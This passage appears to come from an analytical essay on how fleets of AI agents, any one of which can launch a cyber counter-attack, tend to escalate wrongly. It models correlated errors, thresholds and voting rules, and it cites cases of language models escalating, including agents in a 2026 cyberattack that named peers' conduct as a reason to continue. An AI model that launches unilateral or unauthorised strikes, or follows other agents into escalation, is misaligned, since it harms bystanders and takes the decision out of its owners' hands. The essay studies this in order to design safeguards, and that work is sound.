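The errors can also go in the same direction. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that language models making separate trading decisions erred together toward optimism. If agents also shared an optimistic view of whether attacks succeed, every estimate in a fleet would be too high.

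### Splitting the error into a shared and a private part

To see what these correlations mean for the any-one rule, it helps to divide each agent's error in two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a standard formula for this when modelling the mistakes of several language models. With a standard deviation of one day and no average bias, agent i's estimate is

V + √ρ U + √(1−ρ) ξᵢ.

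U is a random error that all agents share, and ξᵢ is agent i's private error. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two agents' total errors is ρ. All the error is private when ρ = 0, and the agents' estimates are identical when ρ = 1.

Once U has a particular value u, only the private errors still vary, and they are independent. An agent then holds back with probability Φ((−V − √ρ u)/√(1−ρ)), where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as before. Raising this to the power N gives the probability that all N agents hold back. Averaging over the possible values of u gives the chance of wrongful escalation:

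P = 1 − ∫ φ(u) Φ((−V − √ρ u)/√(1−ρ))^N du.

| Correlation (ρ) | 9 agents, V = −1 | 100 agents, V = −1 | 100 agents, V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 55% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.8 and V = −1, a hundred agents have a 55% chance of a wrongful strike. The private errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 days, so the highest of the hundred is on average 1.12 days above the shared level, compared with 2.51 days if the agents were independent. That is just enough to outweigh the strike's value of −1, so the fleet tends to strike unless the shared error is somewhat negative, which happens slightly less than half the time.

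A high correlation greatly reduces the curse but does not remove it. Even at 0.9, a hundred agents strike two and a half times as often as one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives the usual formula for how many independent members a correlated group is worth when it combines its votes, N/(1 + (N−1)ρ). For a hundred agents at a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1.2. But under the any-one rule at V = −1, the same hundred agents are as dangerous as between four and five independent ones, so an owner who relied on the voting figure would seriously underestimate the curse.

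*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows the same contrast in real data. Nine language models labelled about a thousand items, and their mistakes were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. But all nine were right on only 29% of items, so at least one was wrong on the other 71%. If any judge could have acted alone on its answer, one wrong judge would have been enough to cause a mistaken action.

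Correlations between yes-or-no mistakes are lower than correlations between the underlying estimates, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of zero. At V = −1, for example, agents whose estimates have a correlation of 0.8 make strike decisions with a correlation of about 0.54. The average correlation of 0.39 between these nine judges' mistakes therefore can't be used directly in the table. It would correspond to a correlation nearer 0.6 between their estimates.

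The bell-curve split may also understate how often every agent is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed. If some intrusions deceive every agent in the same way, reducing the size of the fleet will not prevent those mistakes, because even a single agent would make them.

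Owners often mix models from different developers, hoping to avoid shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested fifteen models on whether claims were true or false, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues explain that the number of joint mistakes depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, and the error rates varied much more.

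Under the any-one rule, mixing models makes a mistaken attack more likely, which is the opposite of what supporters of mixing usually want. The chance that at least one of two models accepts a false claim equals the sum of their error rates minus the chance that both accept it. If diversity makes joint errors rarer while the error rates stay the same, it therefore raises the chance that at least one model errs. Fewer joint errors help when the models must agree before acting, but not when either can launch an attack alone. For the electricity company, replacing nine copies of one model with nine different models would be a poor safeguard if each could still strike by itself.

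### The missing experiment

None of these studies put many agents on one side of a conflict and let any one of them escalate for the whole side. Payne had one model on each side. In the wargame of Rivera and colleagues, each of the eight nations acted for itself, and Anthropic's three agents fought one another because their instructions were incompatible. Touchent, like Jensen and colleagues, tested single advisers. The repeated runs in both studies can stand in for copies in a fleet, but no copy was told that others could act too.

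*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), the nearest experiment, studies groups of AI agents that must each give something up to avoid a collective loss. When every other member contributed exactly its fair share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the whole group to fail. One member's choice could decide the result for everybody, as under the any-one rule. But the experiment involved no enemy, and the harm came from withholding a contribution, which did not require the agent to overrate anything.

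To test this directly, experimenters would set the true value of an attack in advance and give each of several agents its own imperfect evidence about that value. Any agent could launch the attack, all of them would bear the result, and the experimenters would vary the number of agents. Running each agent alone on the same evidence would separate bias from the effect of letting any one agent launch. Repeating the test with copies of one model and with different models would show how much of the error the agents share. The experimenters would also need to vary whether the agents know about one another, because an agent that knows eight others could strike may reasonably demand stronger evidence before striking. Until someone runs such a test, the percentages for whole fleets remain calculations from single-agent behaviour and assumed correlations.

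## How the first agent to act commits the others

The ninth agent had no authority over the other eight, but its strike brought retaliation on all nine networks. One agent's act can commit the whole group because of how the opponent responds, because the members have made promises to each other, or because nobody can undo it. The act can also persuade the other agents to join in.

### How one strike becomes everyone's fight

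The foreign group retaliates against all nine networks because it knows only that the company's systems attacked it. The intruders would learn little if the company explained that a single agent had made a mistake, because a company that had ordered the strike would have every reason to say the same. Such an explanation is more convincing when outsiders can verify it. When officers of a Japanese colonial army invaded Manchuria without orders in 1931, the United States and Britain knew within days that Tokyo had lost control of them. Nicholas Anderson (2025), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that governments did not order, thinks this knowledge probably softened both countries' responses.

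Suppose instead that nine companies run one agent each, and that the intruders can trace a strike and retaliate only against the company responsible. The other eight would then escape the consequences of the mistake. A defence pact removes that protection. If every company has promised to counter-attack whenever the intruders hit any member, retaliation against one company sets off eight more strikes, which give the intruders reason to hit all nine. Such a promise deters attackers best when it is automatic, but an automatic rule also applies when the member provoked the attack. AI agents could carry it out before anyone at the other eight companies had checked who struck first.

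The ninth agent cannot restore the servers it has wiped, so the others now face a different decision. Suppose retaliation is certain, and a second strike would reduce the resulting damage by 0.3 days with no other downside. Agents that rightly opposed the first strike should now support the second. All nine agents might then favour fighting, but their agreement would not be evidence that the first strike was right.

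An agent can commit its owner in the same way. Nicholas Anderson argues that once a country's agents have seized territory without permission, its leaders have reasons to keep it. The resources used to take it can't be recovered, the public may side with the conquerors, and national honour is at stake. People on the frontier often expect their leaders to back them, which makes them bolder. According to the Elliott School's notice of *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025), nearly a quarter of the territory seizures by great powers since the nineteenth century began without the leaders' authorisation. That count covers only territory that the powers went on to acquire, so it doesn't show how often an unauthorised act commits a government.

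The first agent to act sometimes fails to commit the others. In September 1919, Italian soldiers under the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the Adriatic port of Fiume without their government's approval. Public enthusiasm at first made it hard for the government to disown them. But Italy's wartime allies refused to accept the seizure, and in November 1920 Italy signed a treaty that opened the way to the city's independence.

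### A strike as evidence

A strike can also change the other agents' minds. Suppose the agent whose estimate was −0.2 days had considered every value of V equally likely before making that estimate. When it sees another agent strike, it can infer that the other agent's estimate was above zero. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one day, this alone should raise its own estimate to about +0.4, and it would join the attack. But seven other agents could also have struck and did not, so their estimates were presumably below zero. Taking them into account as well lowers the agent's estimate to about −1.0, almost exactly the true value.

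An agent could easily notice the strike and miss the seven decisions to hold back, because a decision to do nothing often leaves no trace in the logs. Copies of one model have another reason to be careful, because another copy's strike may come from an error they share. OpenAI agents involved in a 2026 cyberattack gave their peers' conduct as a reason to continue, although Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), considers it unclear how strongly this influenced them.

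Once every agent has joined in, the agents can be slow to correct the mistake. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) studied rational agents who repeatedly receive private evidence, choose an action, and see what everyone else chose. If early evidence leads all of them to the wrong action, each takes the others' agreement as support, and all of them can persist long after every agent's own evidence has come to favour the right action. When the evidence follows a bell curve, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four agents who share their evidence directly. The agents in this model are harmed only by their own choices, but in a conflict, each period of mistaken agreement would also give the opponent more reason to fight back.

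### Who moves first, and what the others learn from silence

So far the nine agents have all decided at the same moment. If they can choose when to act, the one with the highest estimate tends to go first. Suppose the intruders are moving their data elsewhere, so that a successful strike becomes 5% less valuable every hour. An agent that expects a gain of 2 days gives up 0.1 days by waiting an hour, while one that expects 0.2 days gives up only 0.01. The less optimistic agent also has more to gain from waiting, because a small piece of bad news could change its decision. Agents that expect a strike to do harm lose nothing by waiting.

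Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, found a similar order in a model where agents choose both an action and when to take it. For a large class of delay costs, the agents with the most extreme information act first. As time passes, an agent that has seen nobody act can infer something about what the others know. The agents' decisions cluster together, which looks like blind copying even though they are using their information efficiently.

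Silence from the other agents can therefore restrain an optimistic one. Suppose the ninth agent, whose estimate is +0.8, again has no prior expectation about V and knows that any agent with a higher estimate would strike sooner. Once enough time has passed without a strike to rule out estimates above 3 days among the other eight, it should lower its estimate to about +0.4. Once estimates above 2 days are ruled out, its estimate falls to about zero, and it no longer has a reason to strike.

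Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, build this reasoning into a model of firms deciding when to invest. Each firm picks the time that would be best if its own information were the most favourable among the firms still waiting. The first firm to invest has to consider why no other firm has. An agent could also reason, without waiting, from the assumption that it is the only one in favour. If it neither waits nor reasons this way, it strikes in the first hour and nobody uses the other eight estimates.

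In economic models of investment, the first mover does much less harm. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) describe firms that wait to see what others do, even though delay is costly. Returns are higher when more firms have an opportunity to invest, but each firm knows only whether it has one itself. If every firm waited, none would learn anything, so in equilibrium each firm with an opportunity invests with a probability that makes investing now and waiting one more period equally attractive. If enough firms invest, the others infer that conditions are good and rush to invest too. If too few do, investment collapses, sometimes even though conditions are good.

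In Chamley and Gale's model, firms almost never make unprofitable investments when there are many of them and delay costs little. Their typical mistake is investing too little, which is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. But watching one another doesn't make the firms any richer, because the cost of delay cancels out what they gain by watching.

The models produce this cautious result because each firm's payoff depends only on its own investment, so a pessimistic firm can watch an optimistic one lose money without losing any itself. The other eight agents cannot stay out in this way, because the ninth agent's strike brings retaliation on them too. By the time they learn that the ninth agent was optimistic, it is too late to avoid the fight.

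### The fear of being forestalled

Waiting is less attractive when someone else might act first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms deciding when to invest. The first to invest wins a larger share of the market, but the second can learn from the first one's results. In equilibrium the firms either race to be first or each wait for the other to go. Such races normally have a limit, because a firm that expects a loss can stay out. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, a study of competing investors, finds that fear of a competitor can bring an investment forward no further than the point where its net present value is zero.

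Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this limit disappears when staying out offers no protection. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize X, while the other state gets nothing. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoff from going first is

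πX − (1−π)D − I,

and the expected payoff from going second is

−(1−π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a state prefers to go first whenever πX is greater than I. Suppose π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 10. A state will then race for any prize above 2, although deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 12. If D rises to 100, the prize must be above 102 for deployment to have a positive expected payoff, but the states still race for anything above 2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

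The result assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. If both might hold back, waiting could avoid the disaster altogether, and the size of D would matter again. Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which deals with the choice before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from the disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first.

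Tan also uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a different effect. A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. This reason becomes stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. It comes from distrust of the rival, and a state would have it even if its estimates were all correct, whereas the curse that Bostrom and colleagues described requires errors in the estimates.

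The company's nine agents aren't competing for a prize, but distrust could still lead to a strike that none of them favours. Suppose agent four correctly estimates V at −1, but suspects that a colleague is about to launch a clumsier attack that would set the company back 2 days. If striking first would prevent that attack, agent four would prefer to strike whenever it thought the attack was more likely than not. If several agents suspected one another in this way, each would have a reason to strike first.

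### The Mukden incident

The 1931 invasion of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began with two Japanese staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro. They served in the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force of about 10,400 that guarded a leased territory and a railway there, and they wanted Japan to take the whole region. The cabinet in Tokyo preferred to negotiate and worried about Soviet intervention and economic sanctions. According to Nicholas Anderson, the officers planned for each operation to trigger the next, so that the process would be very hard to stop once it had started. In May 1931 Ishiwara said that the army could stage an incident and "force the nation to go along".

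They planned to act on 27 September. On the 15th, the War Ministry sent a general named Tatekawa to stop any plot, and an accomplice at army headquarters warned Itagaki by cable. The officers moved the invasion forward to the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due. Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out. That night a lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway near the city of Mukden. The conspirators blamed Chinese soldiers, and a Japanese battalion attacked the Chinese barracks in the city. Four hours after the explosion, the Japanese army in Korea received a request for reinforcements and began to mobilise. The Kwantung Army held all of Mukden by one o'clock the next afternoon.

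The cabinet had met at eight that morning and decided to contain the fighting. The war minister passed on the order that evening, but the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931* records that the army kept advancing. Quick and easy victories weakened the case for withdrawal. The public and the press supported the army, while coup plots and assassination attempts by radical nationalists frightened ministers. The cabinet fell in December, and by March 1932 Japan had a puppet state in Manchuria.

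Much of this fits the model. A few officers could start a war without the consent of the government or most of their colleagues, and the whole country bore the consequences. They also hurried because they feared someone would act first to stop them, although they feared their own superiors rather than a rival. The mobilisation in Korea resembles an automatic response rule, since it began on request, hours before the cabinet met.

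However, the officers' success, rather than retaliation, committed Japan. The Chinese commander in Manchuria had ordered his troops not to use force against the Japanese, and the attackers suffered only 24 casualties taking a barracks that housed up to 10,000 men. Unlike the agents in the model, the officers also had aims of their own. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war with the West and wanted Manchuria to prepare for it. Both men later rose to senior rank.

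The officers worried much less than the cabinet about Soviet intervention, and they were right, since the Soviet Union stayed out and even proposed a non-aggression pact. The prime minister's fear of isolation was borne out later, as Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 and became increasingly isolated. It is therefore hard to say how much of the decision came from overestimating the value of the invasion. Hearing the cabinet's view would probably not have stopped the officers, who already knew it and had arranged the invasion to bypass the cabinet.

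## Caution by agents that decide alone

The ninth agent could have doubted its own strike without communicating with the others. It knew that eight other agents could also strike, and that any of them would if it thought a strike worthwhile. An agent that reasons properly from those two facts demands much better evidence than it would if it were the only one able to strike. This reasoning needs no messages, which is useful in a conflict because an intruder may have cut the links between networks and coalition members may not know who else can act.

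### Reasoning as if every other agent had declined

The ninth agent's choice matters only if all eight colleagues hold back. The agent should therefore work out what a strike would be worth if they have all held back, even though it does not know whether they have. Bostrom and colleagues take this step from auction theory, in which a rational bidder offers only what the item would be worth if its bid turned out to be the highest.

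If all eight colleagues hold back, their estimates are presumably below zero, which is evidence against the strike. The strength of that evidence depends on the prior, which is what the agent believed about V before it read its logs. Bostrom and colleagues use a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for both the prior and the errors in the estimates. The prior and the agent's own estimate then carry equal weight, so the expected value of V is half the estimate. A lone agent with an estimate of +1 expects V to be +0.5 and should strike.

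Now suppose that four other agents could strike too. Given the agent's own estimate x, and given that the other four estimates are below zero, the probability density of V is proportional to

φ(v) φ(x − v) Φ(−v)⁴.

Here φ(v) is the prior, φ(x − v) is the likelihood of an estimate of x when the true value is v, and Φ(−v) is the chance that one other agent's estimate is below zero. With x = +1, the expected value of V is −0.54, so the agent should hold back. If just one other agent's estimate is below zero, the expected value falls from +0.5 to +0.06, and with two it falls to −0.21.

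The ninth agent's estimate was +0.8. With this prior, it would expect a gain of 0.4 days from its own logs alone, and a loss of 0.95 days if it also assumed that the other eight estimates were below zero. All eight were below zero, so the assumption brings the agent's expectation close to the true value of −1, although it has not seen the other estimates.

The argument relies on a second strike making no difference. If each extra strike did further damage, the agent would also have to consider the cases in which other agents struck too.

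### The best common threshold

So far the cautious agent has treated its colleagues as naive. If they are cautious too, their silence means less, because a colleague with an estimate of +0.5 would also hold back. What the group needs is a threshold T that works best when every agent strikes only on an estimate above it. Averaged over the prior, the group's payoff from using T is

∫ v φ(v) [1 − Φ(T − v)^N] dv,

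where the square bracket is the probability that at least one of N estimates is above T. Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, compared with 0 for one. The same formula gives 1.45 for nine agents and 2.49 for a hundred. An agent whose estimate exactly equals the best threshold expects V to be zero, given that all the other estimates are lower.

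| Agents | Best threshold | Wrongful escalation at V = −1, threshold 0 | Wrongful escalation at V = −1, best threshold | Missed escalation at V = +1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 9 | 1.45 | 79% | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 2.49 | over 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% |

Nine cautious agents make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one agent deciding for the whole company. Even among nine agents, an error large enough to push the estimate for a strike worth −1 past the threshold is rare, and when a strike is worth making, there are nine chances that an agent's estimate will be high enough to act on. Averaged over the prior, the company gains 0.15 days per opportunity with nine naive agents, 0.28 with a single decision-maker, and 0.34 with nine cautious agents. It would gain 0.40 with perfect knowledge of V.

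Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could apply this method, because human reasoning only roughly follows the rules of probability and the value of an action rarely comes as a single number. The first difficulty is smaller for a fleet of AI agents, because the owner can calculate the threshold once and give it to every agent. But the owner still has to know several things that are hard to find out.

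The right threshold depends on how many agents could act. A hundred agents using the threshold suited to four would launch a strike worth −1 in 90% of cases, while four agents using the threshold suited to a hundred would fail to launch a strike worth +1 in 75% of cases. Members of a coalition may have to guess how many agents could act, though the owner of a fleet can count them.

The owner also has to know how much error the agents share. When copies of one model make the same mistakes, another agent's silence adds little information to an agent's own estimate, so the best threshold is lower. If all nine estimates are identical, the best threshold is zero, as for a single agent. A threshold of 1.45 would then make the fleet miss two-thirds of the strikes worth +1, compared with 16% at a threshold of zero. The correlations that researchers have measured between language models suggest that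 the right threshold for a real fleet lies well inside the range from zero to 1.45, but finding it requires measuring the correlation on the decisions the fleet will face.

A threshold also doesn't stop gross errors, because an agent that badly misreads its logs will clear it no matter how high it is. If each of nine agents has a 1% chance of such a misreading, the chance that at least one starts a disastrous fight is still about 9%.

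Finally, the method works only if every agent uses it. If eight of the nine use a threshold of 1.45 and the ninth strikes whenever its estimate is above zero, the chance of a wrongful strike at V = −1 rises from 6% to 21%. The least cautious agent tends to decide for everyone, just as the most optimistic one does. A company that updates its agents one at a time, or a coalition whose members set their own thresholds, could easily end up with one agent that is less cautious than the rest.

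### Why rational agents still make mistakes

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats the same problem as a game, using a model that two economists built to study juries that must be unanimous. In this version, a strike is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. A wrongful strike and a missed one are equally bad, and all the agents want the right outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

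If each of fifteen agents strikes whenever its own signal is favourable, the agents are not in equilibrium, and the same holds for any group of three or more. Suppose that all fifteen follow this rule and that one of them receives a favourable signal. Its choice matters only if the other fourteen hold back, which means that they all received unfavourable signals. The agent's own signal cancels out one of theirs, and each of the remaining thirteen multiplies the odds against the strike by three. The odds are then about 1.6 million to one that the strike is bad, so the agent does better by ignoring its signal and holding back.

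Universal restraint isn't an equilibrium either. If no agent would ever strike, an agent learns nothing about the others' signals from their inaction. An agent with a favourable signal would then have a 75% chance of being right, and so good reason to strike.

The way out is for agents to act on favourable signals only some of the time. If each agent with a favourable signal strikes with probability g, the others' silence is weak evidence against the strike, and g can take the value at which this evidence exactly offsets the agent's own signal. For fifteen agents the condition is

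0.75 (1 − 0.75g)¹⁴ = 0.25 (1 − 0.25g)¹⁴.

The left side is the chance, when the strike is good, that the agent gets a favourable signal and the other fourteen agents hold back. The right side is the same chance when the strike is bad. Solving the equation shows that each agent with a favourable signal should strike about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues had already noted, in an endnote to the working paper, that agents with signals of this kind should randomise, and that each should act less often as their number grows. Copies of one model would need separate random numbers, because copies that shared one would all strike at once or not at all.

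Fifteen agents using this strategy launch 43% of the bad strikes and miss 18% of the good ones. They do far better than fifteen naive agents, who would launch 99% of the bad strikes, but worse than one agent following its own signal, which launches 25% of the bad strikes and misses 25% of the good ones. If half of all possible strikes are good, the fifteen are wrong 30% of the time and the single agent 25%.

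Adding more rational agents doesn't help. Each agent strikes less often as the group grows, so the average number that strike hardly changes. It stays near 1.6 when the strike is good and 0.55 when it is bad, a three-to-one ratio that reflects the accuracy of a single signal. In very large groups, the chance that at least one agent launches a bad strike approaches 42%, and the chance that nobody launches a good one approaches 19%. Agents could reduce wrongful strikes by acting even less often, but they would then miss more good ones.

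The balance changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. When a wrongful strike is twice as bad as a missed one, large groups launch 18% of bad strikes and miss 54% of good ones. When it is more than three times as bad, a single favourable signal can't justify striking, and in equilibrium the agents never strike. Because they cannot communicate, they would hold back even if all fifteen had received favourable signals, which together would make the case for striking overwhelming.

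These results look much worse than those for the best common threshold, where errors become rarer as the group grows. The two models differ in how strong one agent's evidence can be. With bell-curve errors, a large group can wait for a single estimate so high that it is almost certainly right about the sign of V. With signals that are right 75% of the time, no agent's evidence favours a strike by more than three to one. Evidence from network logs probably falls between the two, since it can sometimes be decisive. But an agent with an extraordinarily high estimate may have misread its logs, and the more likely that is, the closer the agents' situation is to the pessimistic 75% model.

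### What people do when any one of them can act

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people facing this problem are too quick to act on their own judgement. The researchers ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, in which everyone able to force an outcome had the same goal but different information. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges, and in others members of the public played games for money.

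One of the games has rules simple enough that anyone can calculate the best strategy. Baldava's *Unilateralist* describes them as the basis for a computer simulation. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Each player receives a private hint that points to one box and gives the percentage chance, from 51 to 100, that it is right. Players choose how strong a hint they would need before insisting on B. If the group opens the right box, every player wins either one cent or one dollar.

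The best threshold rises with the size of the group, from about 74% for three players to 88% for nine and 96% for forty. The thresholds people chose hardly rose. In Baldava's approximate fit to the data, the average for one-cent prizes was 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of forty. People in groups of three were therefore about as cautious as they should have been, but people in groups of forty behaved as if there were only three of them. If the prize were in A, forty players who all used a threshold of 77% would wrongly open B about nine times in ten, compared with less than one time in ten if they all used 96%.

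The players' thresholds also varied widely, with a fitted standard deviation of about 13.5 points. This makes the problem worse than one would expect from the averages, because the players who accept the weakest hints are the most likely to force the choice.

Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for an outcome that turns out unexpectedly badly, and sometimes decline to force one that looks desirable. The urge to act is usually stronger, but this dislike reduces excessive action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. The size of the prize does not affect the best threshold, yet in Baldava's fit, raising the prize from a cent to a dollar adds 4.4 points to the average threshold. That makes groups of three slightly too cautious and leaves groups of forty far from cautious enough.

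Experience seems to help. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. Those firms bid repeatedly, while an agent deciding whether to start a fight gets fewer chances to learn. Its owner could make up for this by training it in many simulated conflicts where other agents can also strike, and scoring every agent on the group's result.

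### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues turn this caution into a moral rule, the principle of conformity. Under this rule, anyone who acts for the common good and could start or block something alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group would take neither too many such actions nor too few if everyone followed the rule. One way to comply is to use the best common threshold. Another is to defer to the group in deciding what to do while still forming one's own opinion, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

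Some of the rules they propose require no communication at the time of the decision. In their deliberately silly example, only the tallest member may act, and it decides using its own estimate. The company could do the same by naming one agent in advance. This rule is easier to apply than a threshold because it doesn't require knowing how many agents there are or how their errors are distributed. But if the chosen agent has an unusual bias, the others cannot correct it. And if the intruder disables that agent, the company loses the ability to strike back, which it armed nine agents to preserve.

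Under another of their rules, an agent acts only if it believes that most of those able to act would be in favour. This works if agents can predict one another's views, but an agent that has only its own estimate will usually predict that the others agree with it. In the model, an agent with an estimate of +1 expects V to be +0.5, and so gives each colleague a 66% chance of also having a positive estimate. It would therefore expect a majority in favour, and strike. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the rule restrains the most optimistic members only if they realise that they are unusually optimistic. An AI agent might learn this from records of how often copies of its model had favoured a strike in similar cases.

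Agents can also defer to existing laws and customs. A law against private counter-attacks would settle the electricity company's case if all nine agents obeyed it. Deferring to the law is less reliable between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each agent defers to its own national law, the curse reappears among governments, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the one most likely to permit it.

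### Mavericks, whistle-blowers and institutions

Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks have brought much progress, and they think it far from clear that following the principle throughout history would have left the world better off. One reply they give is that unilateral successes may have been rarer than the failures but more spectacular, and so easier to remember. Another is that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, and the curse happened to offset some of that deference.

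The working paper adds a third reply, that humanity may have been lucky. Hundreds of separate gambles would be unlikely to succeed by luck alone, but scientists and inventors were in effect making one large bet that new knowledge would do more good than harm, and one bet can easily succeed by luck. If past mavericks were lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing it would help only where people no longer defer too much.

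*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that deference to the group is still strong and that improvements already face too many obstacles. It lists the instinct to agree with a group, loyalty to friends, punishments for dissent ranging from a lost promotion to execution, and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. It argues that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle.

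This objection is serious for people but applies poorly to AI agents. An agent has no friends to lose and no fear of prison, and nobody has shown that anything similar makes agents less likely to escalate. In Payne's nuclear games, no model ever chose to concede anything. If an owner trained its agents to be extremely reluctant to strike, the objection would be somewhat stronger, and the right threshold would be lower.

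The post's examples of beneficial mavericks also give little support for lone attacks. Two of them, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, defied people whose aims they rejected, so they did not belong to a group that disagreed only about how to reach a common goal. Another, Ignaz Semmelweis, urged doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try on one ward and abandon if it failed.

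The example closest to escalation is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a faulty warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Arkoudas recounts in *On AI Ethics and Regulation* that Petrov suspected a computer error and did not follow protocol. Because he acted alone in refusing to escalate, his case supports giving individuals the power to stop an attack, but not the power to launch one. The post calls for particular caution with weapons technology, but argues that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor danger there because everyone understands the potential harm. The company's nine agents all understand that retaliation is harmful, but they disagree about whether the harm would outweigh the gain in one particular case, and that disagreement is enough for the most optimistic of them to strike.

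Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case for the principle. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include people who could not leak the papers but had a stake in them, such as the American public. A commenter on the post argues instead that many of the insiders had taken part in what the papers exposed. Their silence may have reflected self-interest, in which case it was poor evidence about the common good.

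Including everyone with a stake in the decision would usually strengthen the case for restraint, since a fight harms many people who have no say in starting it. The company's customers would lose power during the retaliation, and the servers the agents want to wipe may belong to bystanders whose machines the intruders have taken over. The commenter's point is a reason to discount the silence of colleagues who have a motive to keep quiet. If an intruder had subverted some of the nine agents to prevent a counter-attack, their silence would be no evidence that the counter-attack was a mistake. An honest agent that suspected this would be right to use a lower threshold.

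The working paper raises another objection, which the 2016 article leaves out. A principle that helps groups act together also helps harmful groups. If any boss in a criminal cartel can break it up by walking out, society may prefer that the bosses decide without considering what the others think. Likewise, an aggressor's fleet would be more effective if its agents stopped striking impulsively. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a boss who walks out weakens the cartel, whereas an agent that strikes rashly harms the victims as well as its own side.

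Armstrong accepts the argument of the 2016 article but doubts that people often need to apply it. Many institutions already cope with overoptimistic individuals, and some depend on them. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even though many rivals are screening the same molecules, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people expect to fail. Armstrong also thinks it unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because governments are used to settling such matters through long negotiations.

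This objection has little force for agents under the any-one rule. The drug researcher can safely be optimistic because others will check the molecule before any patient takes it, but nobody checks the ninth agent's decision to counter-attack before the servers are wiped. Long negotiations don't help either when a program can strike within seconds. If the company added a review before each strike took effect, its agents would be in the researcher's position and could propose strikes freely.

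Armstrong names three kinds of situation in which people should still take the curse seriously: small risks of extreme harm, areas with little regulation, and new technologies. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. Disasters that rarely happen leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models, which produce very different estimates. This wider spread puts the most optimistic estimate further from the truth. Retaliation by an opponent who has never been attacked before is a risk of this kind. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors to two days, for example, would raise nine naive agents' chance of launching a strike worth −2 from 19% to 79%.

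## Voting rules and quorums

Relying on each agent to be cautious fails if even one is not, because under the any-one rule that agent can still strike. Under a quorum rule, the electricity company's systems launch a counter-attack only when at least k of the nine agents approve. Each agent has one vote, so the most optimistic agent cannot strike alone if k is greater than 1. A quorum of 1 is the any-one rule, 5 is a simple majority and 9 is unanimity.

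Raising k makes wrongful escalation rarer and missed escalation more common. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study this trade-off for organisations that accept or reject projects. If each of n members independently approves a project with probability a, the chance that at least k of them approve it is the sum, for j from k to n, of

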